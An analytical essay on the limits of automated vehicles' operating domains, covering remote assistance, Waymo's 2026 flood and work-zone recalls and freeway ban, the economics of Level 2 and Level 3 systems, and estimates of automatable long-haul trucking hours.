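Delay explains the low speeds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a vehicle would travel about 15 m at 65 mph, or about 2 m at 10 mph, before a remote driver's response could reach it, even if the driver reacted instantly. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A half-second delay matters much less for a parked car waiting for advice, as long as the scene has not changed.

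*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) compares the two methods for driverless trucks that run between hubs. The table follows its assessment, except for the row on ice.

| Condition | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Work zone or crash scene | Can guide the truck, but usually only after it has stopped | Can drive it through |
| Miles without lane markings | Poorly suited | Can cover the distance |
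| Fog, heavy rain or snow | Can advise on a new route | Can interpret some unclear scenes, but depends on the same obscured sensors |
| Ice | Can advise on a new route | Cannot restore grip |
| Patchy mobile coverage | Can tolerate short interruptions | Unsuitable |
| Sudden hazard in traffic | Too slow | Usually too slow |

Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and based the comparison on reasoning rather than trials. Even so, Hans makes fairly modest claims for remote driving. Neither method helps much with the weather that keeps the imaginary truck off the road, and both are more useful for unusual road layouts.

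Remote assistance can also go wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although all seven companies that Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. All seven also declined to disclose how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a company's domain depends on remote help.

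Staffing limits how many vehicles can get help at once. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That is enough if requests arrive at random and take a few minutes each. But a storm can push many vehicles out of their domain at the same time. If one in twenty requested help at once, there would be 150 requests for 70 agents.

Brettin and colleagues identify a problem with using remote driving to cover conditions an automated system cannot handle. Suppose a vehicle reaches a work zone outside its domain and a remote driver takes over. If the connection fails halfway through, the remote driver can no longer stop the vehicle safely, and nobody has designed the automated system to do so there. The vehicle might brake hard in front of a truck or hit a worker. Redundant networks reduce this risk but cannot remove it, because the vehicle's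 developer does not control the mobile phone masts.

Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system on the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the remote connection. Such a system could be simpler than one that drives the whole route, because it only has to bring the vehicle to an acceptable stop. In a work zone, it would still have to detect the workers and barriers and find somewhere to stop among them.

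## Floods and freeway work zones: where restriction failed

In 2026, Waymo cars drove into flood water and into closed freeway lanes. The company had permitted driving on those roads and in that weather, so its restrictions did not prevent the incidents, and the cars failed to stop on their own.

### Flood water

On 20 April an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The car was in San Antonio during severe weather, and nobody was hurt, according to FOX6's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

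The car had detected the water, so the failure was in its response. Braking from 40 mph on a wet road takes about 41 m, plus 18 m for a one-second delay. Waymo did not report how far the car was from the water when it detected it, but the car had room to slow down and may well have been able to stop.

Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads its cars may slow but not stop for a flooded lane, even after detecting that the lane could be impassable. Waymo did not explain why. One plausible reason is that most standing water on roads is shallow, its depth is hard to judge from the surface, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road would risk being hit from behind.

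Waymo restricted its cars the same day, changing their maps and its weather rules to avoid times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. On 24 April its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The company owns all of them, so it had no customers to notify.

The recall was unusual because the interim remedy was a narrower "approved scope of operation". Waymo had not yet changed how its cars respond to deep water. NHTSA did not treat the restriction as the final remedy. Its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), has the heading "Remedy Not Supplied" and requires Waymo to file an amended report describing a final remedy.

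The restriction depended on knowing where and when roads would flood. In May, about a month after Waymo tightened its rules, a downpour in Atlanta trapped a car before the company's weather triggers had taken effect. Waymo anticipated the November storm in San Francisco. It reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at around 11 a.m. on 18 November, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection at Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

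Stopping short of deep water is safer than driving into it, but a car that stops in an intersection can hold up buses and ambulances. The only sure way to avoid both is to keep the cars off the streets during floods. Waymo tried this five days later. On the evening of 22 November, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, announced that the company had agreed to pause its service from the next day, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high "king" tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause covered the Bay Area, where forecasters expected storms around Thanksgiving (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

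### Closed ramps and rows of cones

The first freeway failures occurred in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction by driving between the cones that closed them off. Waymo reported that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. For instance, a car moving aside for a slow truck might treat a coned-off lane as free space. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that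 at least one rider was on board during the year's work-zone entries and feared for their life, and Waymo offered three free rides.

The Phoenix and Bay Area failures probably needed different fixes. A list of planned closures could have warned the Phoenix cars before they reached the ramp. But a car passing cones at speed has to detect the boundary of the closed lane itself, because even an accurate list may not show where the crew put the cones that night.

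Waymo stopped driverless freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. The company began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway service from 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed a car that detected it might be in one, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo made operational changes too, including giving remote assistants more scope to help a car that had entered a zone. Slowing down and remote help matter most after a car has entered a zone by mistake, so Waymo evidently allowed for the possibility that some still would.

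### The November ban

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars slow or hold back the traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to Potter's description of the video in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

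Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that a construction crew had marked off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The order changed the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo may still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. After the order became public on 17 November, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, although the DMV has no authority outside California. The change affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto,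 2026) counts 13 Waymo operating areas, including these five, while Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas.

Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, covering its 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. It had no permanent fix as of 30 November, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

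### Hazards that an operator cannot switch off

Operators had difficulty keeping their cars away from floods and roadworks because they could not reliably identify these conditions in advance. An operator can close a road type, a district or a time of day to its cars by changing a setting, but it has no setting for a lane that a crew closed an hour ago. It has to restrict something else that it can identify in advance, which usually excludes many safe trips as well. The incomplete list of conditions that Koopman and Fratrik warned about was not the main problem, since the British taxonomy includes both floods and roadworks.

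| Hazard | Why a stored map can miss it | What the operator can restrict instead |
|---|---|---|
| Flood water | It can rise within minutes | Certain roads in bad weather, or a whole city's service |
| Coned-off freeway lane | Crews set out and remove the cones | Freeways |
| Police traffic break | It moves along with the traffic | Freeways |
| Officer directing traffic | The officer may arrive without notice | Nothing narrower than large areas of city streets |
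| Stopped school bus | It stops for only a few minutes | Bus routes or school hours |

The table includes school buses because they have caused Waymo a similar problem. In November NHTSA began examining whether an earlier software update had failed to keep Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

The less closely such a substitute follows the hazard, the more unaffected trips it excludes. Suppose that one freeway trip in 50 would pass a lane closure. A ban on freeways then excludes 49 unaffected trips for every one that would have passed a closure. The ban is still worthwhile if entering a closed lane is dangerous enough, but the operator loses those 49 trips because it can't tell the two kinds apart.

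Writing "no work zones" into the domain would not by itself have solved this problem. The specification for the imaginary sunny-highway truck excludes work zones, but the truck has to recognise a work zone to avoid it, and some of Waymo's cars failed to do that. The exclusion would still spare the truck from driving among workers and machinery. But when a crew closes one lane of a freeway, avoiding the work zone usually means driving in the next lane, and the seven Bay Area cars entered the closure from the lane next to it.

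Better maps can help with planned closures. An operator can get the schedule from a road agency and route its cars around the closure. Part of Waymo's June remedy dealt with planned zones. A schedule doesn't cover an emergency closure, a crew that starts early or a traffic break. Three cars entered the same closure on Route 101, so if the first car warned the others, the warning came too late.

Seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake on one day. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may read it correctly. Waymo's cars run similar software, so a local change in the road can cause many errors before anyone intervenes, although the company can also send every car a correction at once.

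### Waymo's reply and the DMV's case

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also cited its overall record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The thirteen work-zone entries in April and May caused no collisions or injuries either, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, and Waymo reported none from the eleven in October and November.

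This is reassuring, but 24 entries are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is safe. If each entry had the same independent chance of causing a collision, 24 entries without a collision would put the 95% upper bound on that chance at about 12%. The entries were not independent, because several cars met similar conditions on the same day, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent entries would be.

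The overall crash record is also a poor test of safety in work zones. Suppose that a thousandth of Waymo's 271 million driverless miles were in work zones, and that its cars had ten times the average human injury-crash rate there. That would add about ten injury crashes to the roughly 180 on record, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%. Waymo's cars could therefore pose a serious danger to road workers without noticeably changing the figure the company cites.

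The DMV based its case on the repeated incidents and the risk to construction workers. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that Waymo's freeway operations were an "imminent hazard" because its cars kept entering zones where construction workers and equipment were present. He added that the latest incidents had followed restrictions and corrective actions after 18 May. By November, Waymo's cars were still entering work zones after the company had repaired its software, so there was less reason to give it more time than there might have been after a first failure.

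Whether the hazard was imminent depends partly on how often new entries would occur. There were eleven in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, a rate of about 16 in two months. If each entry had a 1% chance of causing a collision, the chance of at least one collision during a two-month investigation would be about 15%. At 5% per entry, it would be about 56%. These figures cover all of Waymo's freeway operations, not only those in California, and not every collision would injure someone. But a worker on foot has little protection from a car at freeway speed, and the DMV did not have to know which probability was closer, or wait for a casualty, before acting.

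Human drivers enter closed lanes too. If they do so more often per mile than Waymo's cars, banning the cars could make work zones more dangerous, because some passengers would ride the same freeways with a human driver. Comparing the two requires knowing how many closures each group passed and how often it entered them. Neither the DMV's published reasoning nor Waymo's reply includes either figure. The recurrence after two software updates is a strong reason for a temporary ban, but without those figures it does not show that Waymo's cars are worse than people at avoiding roadworks.

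The June software may still have made each encounter with a closure safer. The November recall counts entries only from 1 October, and Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn than in the spring, so the number of encounters could have grown. Even so, the software did not make entries rare enough for the DMV.

### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

The main advantage of restricting the domain is speed. Waymo changed its flood rules on the day of the San Antonio incident and stopped freeway driving the day after the seven Bay Area entries. New software took another 28 days to start reaching the cars, and freeway service took 37 days to resume. During those 37 days, Waymo could prevent a repeat without knowing exactly what was wrong.

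A restriction also works more reliably when it concerns something fixed. A car that is never routed onto freeways cannot enter a freeway work zone, regardless of how well its software handles cones. Flood restrictions are less reliable because they depend on predicting floods, and a rule cautious enough to cover every storm would cause many false alarms.

Restricting service kept Waymo's driverless cars off California freeways for about 56 of the 195 days between 19 May and 30 November, or 29% of the time. The cars could still use city streets, so the company could serve many of the same passengers. However, longer routes keep each car busy for more time per trip, and some airport or cross-town rides may become too slow to sell. A trucking company whose whole route is one interstate would have to stop altogether.

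A restricted car can also encounter the same hazard on roads where it is still allowed to drive. Cars kept off freeways still encounter cones and hand signals on city streets. Mistakes there usually happen at lower speeds and do less harm, but the car still lacks the ability to handle these situations reliably. Likewise, a rule about floods on faster roads doesn't cover ordinary city streets, where flooding requires a separate measure.

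Waymo's filings show the difference between restricting a car and repairing it. NHTSA asks how the manufacturer has corrected the problem in vehicles now being produced. For floods, Waymo answered that new vehicles use "the latest scope of operation". For work zones, it answered in July that they receive "the latest software release". Changing the scope keeps the car out of some situations where it can fail, while new software is meant to change what the car does in those situations and still has to be shown to work.

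Keeping driverless cars out of freeway work zones makes it harder to show that the software can handle them, because the cars gain no further experience of work zones in service. Waymo can collect some experience through freeway tests with specialists on board, closed courses and simulation. It needs to test many different closures, because the June software had presumably passed the company's own checks before cars failed again in October.

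Potter reports that Waymo must show the DMV that its driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before its cars can return to freeways. The DMV has set no date for a decision. Until Waymo satisfies it, the cars cannot drive on any freeway, even one that is open, dry and free of roadworks.

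## What a restricted system is worth when a human stays at the wheel

A stretch of road that the system cannot handle reduces a private car's usefulness much less than a driverless taxi's, because the car's owner can drive that stretch. But the owner has to be at the wheel for the whole trip, so automation can offer only an easier drive at Level 2 and some free time at Level 3.

### Supervised driving

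At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road throughout, so the main benefit is comfort. A car that steers and keeps its distance makes a long drive less tiring, and people will pay for that. BMW charges €1,450 for hands-free Level 2 driving on its iX3 electric SUV, according to BMWBlog. Mercedes-Benz plans to charge $3,950 for three years of its newest Level 2 system on its small CLA saloon, ArenaEV reported.

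Level 2 may also prevent some crashes, but the saving to a private buyer is probably small. Automatic emergency braking works whether or not Level 2 is on, so the benefit of Level 2 includes only the additional crashes it prevents. Suppose crashes cost a driver $1,000 a year on average, a fifth of that cost arises where the driver uses the system, and the system prevents a quarter of that fifth. The saving is then $50 a year, and it disappears if the driver trusts the system too much and stops watching.

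### The value of freed hours

At Level 3 the driver may do something else while the system drives. The net value of the feature to its owner, per year, is

*V* = *H* × *w* − *P*

where *H* is the number of hours a year that the system drives inside its domain, *w* is the value to the driver of not having to watch the road for an hour, and *P* is the yearly price. The trip takes as long as before, so *w* is usually lower than the value of arriving an hour earlier. It may approach an hourly wage for someone who can answer email in the car, and be close to zero for someone who would listen to the radio either way.

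Suppose a commuter makes 440 trips a year of 50 minutes each, or 367 hours in total. Each trip includes 15 minutes on city streets and 35 on a freeway. On the freeway, 15 minutes are in traffic slower than 40 mph, 10 are at 40 to 59 mph, and 10 are faster. If light, weather and roadworks allow Level 3 driving 60% of the time, a system limited to freeway traffic below 40 mph would drive for 66 hours a year, or 18% of the commuter's time in the car.

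The table uses invented values of $15 for an hour free of supervision and $5 for a supervised but less tiring hour. The Level 3 price is $2,500 a year, from Mercedes' American subscription. The Level 2 price is that of Mercedes' planned subscription, spread over three years.

| Feature | Hours a year | Value per hour | Price per year | Net value per year | Break-even value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
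| Level 3, up to 40 mph | 66 | $15 | $2,500 | −$1,510 | $38 |
| Level 3, up to 59 mph | 110 | $15 | $2,500 | −$850 | $23 |
| Level 3, up to 81 mph | 154 | $15 | $2,500 | −$190 | $16 |
| Level 2, whole trip | 367 | $5 | $1,317 | +$517 | $3.60 |

The supervised system is the better purchase here. Each hour of it is worth only a third as much, but it works for the whole trip and costs about half as much. A commuter who already has Level 2 would gain even less from Level 3, because Level 2 already provides some comfort in the same traffic jam.

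Luxury-car buyers may value their time far more highly. At $60 an hour, the 40 mph system would be worth $3,960 a year, well above its price. But if the 15 minutes of slow traffic come in three five-minute stretches, and the driver loses two minutes of each to settling into a task and putting it away, only nine useful minutes remain. The yearly total then falls to about 40 hours, worth $2,376, which is less than the subscription costs.

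### The limits of Drive Pilot and BMW's system

Two Level 3 systems reached private buyers in Germany, and both had very small domains. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot there in May 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in 2024. To be approved in Europe, such systems must meet *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which confines them to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation originally capped the speed at 60 km/h (37 mph). Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h (81 mph), but a system that exceeds 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during an emergency stop, for instance to reach the shoulder.

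Within these bounds, the manufacturer declares when its system will hand back control. The regulation requires suitable weather but sets no figure for rain or visibility. It does not apply in the United States, where Mercedes needed permission from individual states and obtained it in California and Nevada.

| | Drive Pilot in California | BMW Personal Pilot L3 in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 40 mph | 60 km/h (37 mph) |
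| Roads | Approved freeway sections, in dense traffic | Motorways with separated carriageways |
| Light | Daylight only | Day and night |
| Weather | No heavy rain, heavy fog or flooded roads | No rainy or wintry conditions below 3°C |
| Other exclusions | City streets and construction zones | Construction zones and toll plazas |
| Price | From $2,500 a year | €6,000 at launch, later €5,110 |

The Drive Pilot limits come from the California DMV, which issued the permit in June 2023, and from Mercedes-Benz (2023). BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* gives the launch terms, and BMWBlog lists the later price and the exclusions.

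Slow traffic jams are a sensible place to start using automated driving. On a dry road, a car needs about 20 m to brake from 60 km/h, compared with 95 m from 130 km/h, and many drivers would be happy to look away from the road in a jam. But a system restricted to jams becomes unavailable as soon as the traffic clears, even on an empty motorway on a sunny day.

Mercedes later raised the German version's top speed to 95 km/h (59 mph). It kept the price at €5,950 and gave existing owners the update for free, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024). Under certain conditions, drivers could then use the system in flowing traffic on the whole 13,191 km Autobahn network, and watch television, read a newspaper or work while it drove.

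### The request to take over

These activities have to stop when the car reaches the edge of its domain. The system issues a takeover request, which the UN regulation calls a "transition demand", and keeps driving while it waits for a response. The request starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and any film on the car's own screen stops. Within four seconds, the warning has to intensify and include a vibration. If the driver still has not responded, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once. The car then switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

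For a planned event, such as the driver's exit, the system has to make the request early enough for an unanswered one to end in a stop before the exit. At speed *v* this takes a distance of at least

*d* = 10*v* + *v*²/8

with *v* in metres per second. The first term is the ten-second wait, and the second is braking at 4 m/s². The result is about 200 m at 60 km/h and 520 m at 130 km/h. A map can easily give that much warning of an exit. It can't do so for a load that has just fallen off a truck. For unplanned events, the system has to make the request when it detects the problem and deal with the problem itself until the driver takes over. A Level 3 system that meets sudden rain may therefore have to drive in it for at least ten seconds.

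Ten seconds is well above the average time drivers need to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and defined takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds. But the averages of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and within a study a few drivers usually take much longer than the rest, so a time limit based on the average would be too short for the slowest drivers.

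A driver who responds slowly may not have needed the time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond when there was no emergency. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given more time generally take longer to respond, and that they drive better afterwards. Past some point, extra time stops helping, and a driver may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. The reviewers suggest that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. This approach is promising but untested at scale, and many of the studies behind it used simulators, where response times can differ considerably from those in real cars.

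The danger can also continue after a driver first touches the brake. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems on real roads, and examined 6,206 in which the car was simply keeping its lane or following traffic. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if neither vehicle changed speed, was lowest in the five seconds after the switch-off rather than the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

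This doesn't show that the system would have done better if the driver had left it on, because any braking takes time to widen a shrinking gap. The drivers were also already supposed to be watching the road. In almost two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they began to act before the system disengaged. A Level 3 user looking up from a newspaper first has to work out what is happening, so the ten seconds of continued automated driving are essential.

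Some cars give far less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before they drifted out of their lane. A driver can respond in time only by watching constantly, as Level 2 requires.

The need for a human fallback also limits what a Level 3 driver may do. The UN regulation requires the car to confirm at least every 30 seconds that the driver is available, using two separate signs such as blinking and deliberate head movement. If it cannot, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request within another 15 seconds. It also issues a request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. The driver can read but cannot sleep or move to the back seat, which lowers the value of each hour freed from driving, especially on a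 long night drive.

### Why both companies withdrew Level 3

BMW and Mercedes had been the only companies offering Level 3 in Germany, but neither offers it on the current version of its flagship saloon. Mercedes left Drive Pilot off the facelifted 2026 S-Class, according to WardsAuto. In February 2026, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW would drop its system from the 7 Series facelift due in late April, and BMW confirmed this the next month.

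Few Americans ever had Drive Pilot. Mercedes had 65 equipped cars for sale in California on 11 April 2024 and sold one of them soon afterwards, according to state records cited in *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S.* (Jones, 2024). A software update in June 2025 covered 114 cars nationwide, according to *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (Mercedes-Benz USA, 2025), though that count may omit cars built with the new software. Mercedes sold about 6,500 S-Class saloons in a year, according to Consumer Reports, but it offered Drive Pilot in only two states, so these figures do not give the share of eligible buyers who chose it. If all 114 owners had paid $2,500 a year, Mercedes would have earned only $285,000 annually.

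BMW said demand "was not at a stage where we could be profitable", BMWBlog reported. For Mercedes, heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* explains that too few customers wanted a system that was limited to 95 km/h, had many other restrictions and could require them to take over within seconds. Mercedes had already raised the system's top speed by more than half without raising the price, so a moderately larger domain was evidently not enough. But the faster version had been on sale for only about a year, and Mercedes may have planned the new S-Class before it could see the effect on demand.

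The technology was also expensive for the number of hours it could be used. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) gives this as a reason for both withdrawals. Drive Pilot needed a lidar, a rear camera, microphones to hear sirens, a sensor for road wetness, and duplicate steering, braking and electrical systems. A car needs this equipment whether it drives itself for 60 hours a year or 300. Mercedes told WardsAuto that to reach Level 3, its new Level 2 cars would mainly need to add duplicate steering, braking and power systems.

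The law raised the cost of Level 3 systems and reduced their market. At Level 3 the manufacturer is liable while the system drives, and S&P Global (2026) considers this the main reason Level 2 and Level 3 have developed so differently. Each additional hour of use therefore increases the manufacturer's exposure, but a buyer who has paid a fixed price pays nothing more. Countries also have to write the UN regulation into national law. Few have, and S&P Global names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany. In the United States, Mercedes found state-by-state certification complex.

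Both companies have turned to Level 2 systems that work in many more places. Mercedes' new system can drive from address to address in a city under supervision. It allows hands-free driving at up to 85 mph on approved highways, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* reports that selected California owners get early access in December 2026 and the rest of the country follows in spring 2027. A company can also use supervised cars to learn about roads that its unsupervised systems cannot yet handle.

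Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. In the commuter example, the higher speed more than doubles the usable hours, but the system still falls slightly short of paying for itself. It would be worth more to someone who drives long distances on motorways every week. The withdrawals are strong evidence against selling Level 3 for traffic jams at these prices, but we can infer little from them about a system that could drive most of a four-hour motorway trip.

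### Trucks with an alert or a sleeping driver

A haulier still pays a truck driver who has to supervise or stand by, so freeing an hour of the driver's time saves nothing unless the driver can do other useful work in it. An observer who only rides along, as on some of Aurora's trucks, must also be paid. A supervised system may still pay for itself by reducing crashes, cutting fuel use or keeping drivers in the job longer.

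If time on standby counts as driving, a Level 3 system does not extend the driver's working day. US rules allow 11 hours of driving after 10 consecutive hours off duty. A 1,200-mile haul at an average of 60 mph needs 20 hours of driving, so a lone driver covers 11 hours, rests for 10 and drives the last 9. Ignoring shorter breaks, the trip takes 30 hours with or without the system.

The calculation changes if the driver can sleep in the cab while the truck drives itself and those hours count as rest. If the driver covers the first and last five hours and sleeps through the ten in between, the trip takes 20 hours. The table uses illustrative costs of $10 an hour for the truck, moving or parked, and $30 for each hour the driver spends driving. It leaves out fuel and the price of the automated system.

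| Arrangement | Trip time | Truck | Driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, with or without a system that needs an alert driver | 30 hours | $300 | $600 | $900 |
| Driver sleeps aboard, rest unpaid | 20 hours | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| Driver sleeps aboard, rest at half pay | 20 hours | $200 | $450 | $650 |
| Driver sleeps aboard, rest at full pay | 20 hours | $200 | $600 | $800 |

Even if the haulier pays drivers in full while they sleep, it saves $100 because the truck doesn't stand still for ten hours. The rest of the possible saving depends on how much pay drivers accept for sleeping in a moving truck. Many long-haul drivers already sleep in their cabs without hourly pay, and in two-driver teams one person sleeps while the other drives. Regulators would have to decide whether sleep counts as rest when nobody else is at the wheel.

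A sleeping driver cannot be the fallback, so the truck has to operate at Level 4 for those ten hours and reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The developer has to meet the same safety standard on that stretch as for a driverless truck. But having a driver aboard makes the rest of the operation easier. The driver can handle the city streets at both ends, so the haulier doesn't need transfer hubs, the yards near highways where driverless trucks exchange trailers with human-driven ones. If rain forces the truck to stop, the driver can wake up and continue once alert, whereas a driverless truck has to wait for the weather to clear or for someone to fetch it.

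But waking the driver interrupts the rest that makes the arrangement worthwhile. If the truck has a 5% chance of leaving its domain in any given hour, the chance of ten undisturbed hours is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the rules require continuous rest, an interrupted driver may have to start again, and the truck may lose most of the time it had gained. The domain also has to match the hours when people can sleep. The imaginary sunny-highway truck drives itself only in daylight, so its driver would have to sleep during the day and drive at night.

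## How to estimate the share of driving inside a domain

A haulier that removes the driver, or lets the driver sleep in the cab, gains only on driving inside the truck's domain. The eligible share is the fraction of all driving under consideration that falls inside that domain. Anyone valuing a restricted system has to estimate this share first, because the possible savings depend on it.

Some economic models do not estimate the share of driving inside a domain. Taylor and Waschik (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy*, estimated that automating long-haul trucks would raise US output by 0.35 to 0.40% by 2050, or $72 to $84 billion in the 2018 economy. They expected long-haul trucking to be automated first because it uses limited-access highways, with long uninterrupted drives and few other duties for drivers. Their scenarios differ in how fast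 hauliers adopt the technology, but all assume that a truck equipped with it needs no long-haul driver in any region or weather. If the gain were proportional to the hours automated, a domain covering a tenth of long-haul hours would yield $7 to $8 billion.

### An estimate for long-haul trucks

In his Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, *Technology Policy Challenges of Electric and Automated Vehicles*, Mohan (2022) worked with his adviser, Parth Vaishnav, to estimate how many hours of truck drivers' work automation could replace. The estimate accounted for region and season.

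The two researchers assumed that hauliers would use transfer hubs, with human drivers covering only the stretches before the first hub and after the second. The eligible driving is then all of the highway driving between the hubs.

The shipments came from the 2017 Commodity Flow Survey, a government sample of what American businesses send and where. The researchers kept the nearly 1.5 million truck shipments that travelled more than 150 miles. They looked up routes in Google Maps and counted stretches with an average speed of at least 50 mph as highway and slower stretches as urban. They then applied the resulting proportions to the distance recorded in the survey.

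They then calculated the hours of work each shipment required and added up the hours in four scenarios, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

| Highway driving added | Cumulative share of operator-hours |
|---|---|
| Trips within and between southern, sunny states, all year | 10% |
| Trips in all other states from April to September | Over 50% |
| Trips of more than 500 miles in the remaining months | 33 percentage points more |
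| All remaining long-haul trips | 94% |

These figures leave less than 11 points for the last step, which adds autumn and winter trips of 150 to 500 miles outside the South. The order of the steps affects how much each one adds. Trips of more than 500 miles add only 33 points here because the first two steps already counted many of them. If the warmer months have a similar mix of trips, long trips make up roughly two-thirds or more of all operator-hours.

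The jump from 10% to over half is about what we would expect if freight followed the same seasonal pattern as traffic overall. NHTSA publishes the number of fatal crashes in each month of 2024 and the rate per mile. Dividing the number of crashes by the rate gives the miles driven each month, and 52% of the year's miles fall between April and September. Adding 52% of the other 84 percentage points to the South's 10 gives 54%. The monthly figures cover all vehicles, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that freight has no strong seasonal pattern of its own.

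The researchers were mainly interested in employment. Companies developing driverless trucks have argued that cheaper freight will create enough short-haul jobs to replace the lost long-haul ones. Mohan found little support for this, because most of the work is on the highway. He calculated that a 50% rise in demand would lower the share of hours at risk only from 94% to 89%. Simple proportion gives an even smaller effect, since a 50% rise would increase the 6% of hours left to human drivers only to 9%.

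### One shipment through the calculation

Suppose a shipment needs *T*ₕ hours of highway driving and *T*ᵤ hours of urban driving, with half of the urban driving at each end. Under the 11-hour driving limit, the driver can do 11 − *T*ᵤ/2 hours on the highway on the first day. If the highway leg takes longer than that, the calculation adds 10 hours for each rest:

*O*ₕ = *T*ₕ + 10 × ⌈(*T*ₕ − (11 − *T*ᵤ/2)) / 11⌉

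*O*ₕ is the number of highway operator-hours, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.

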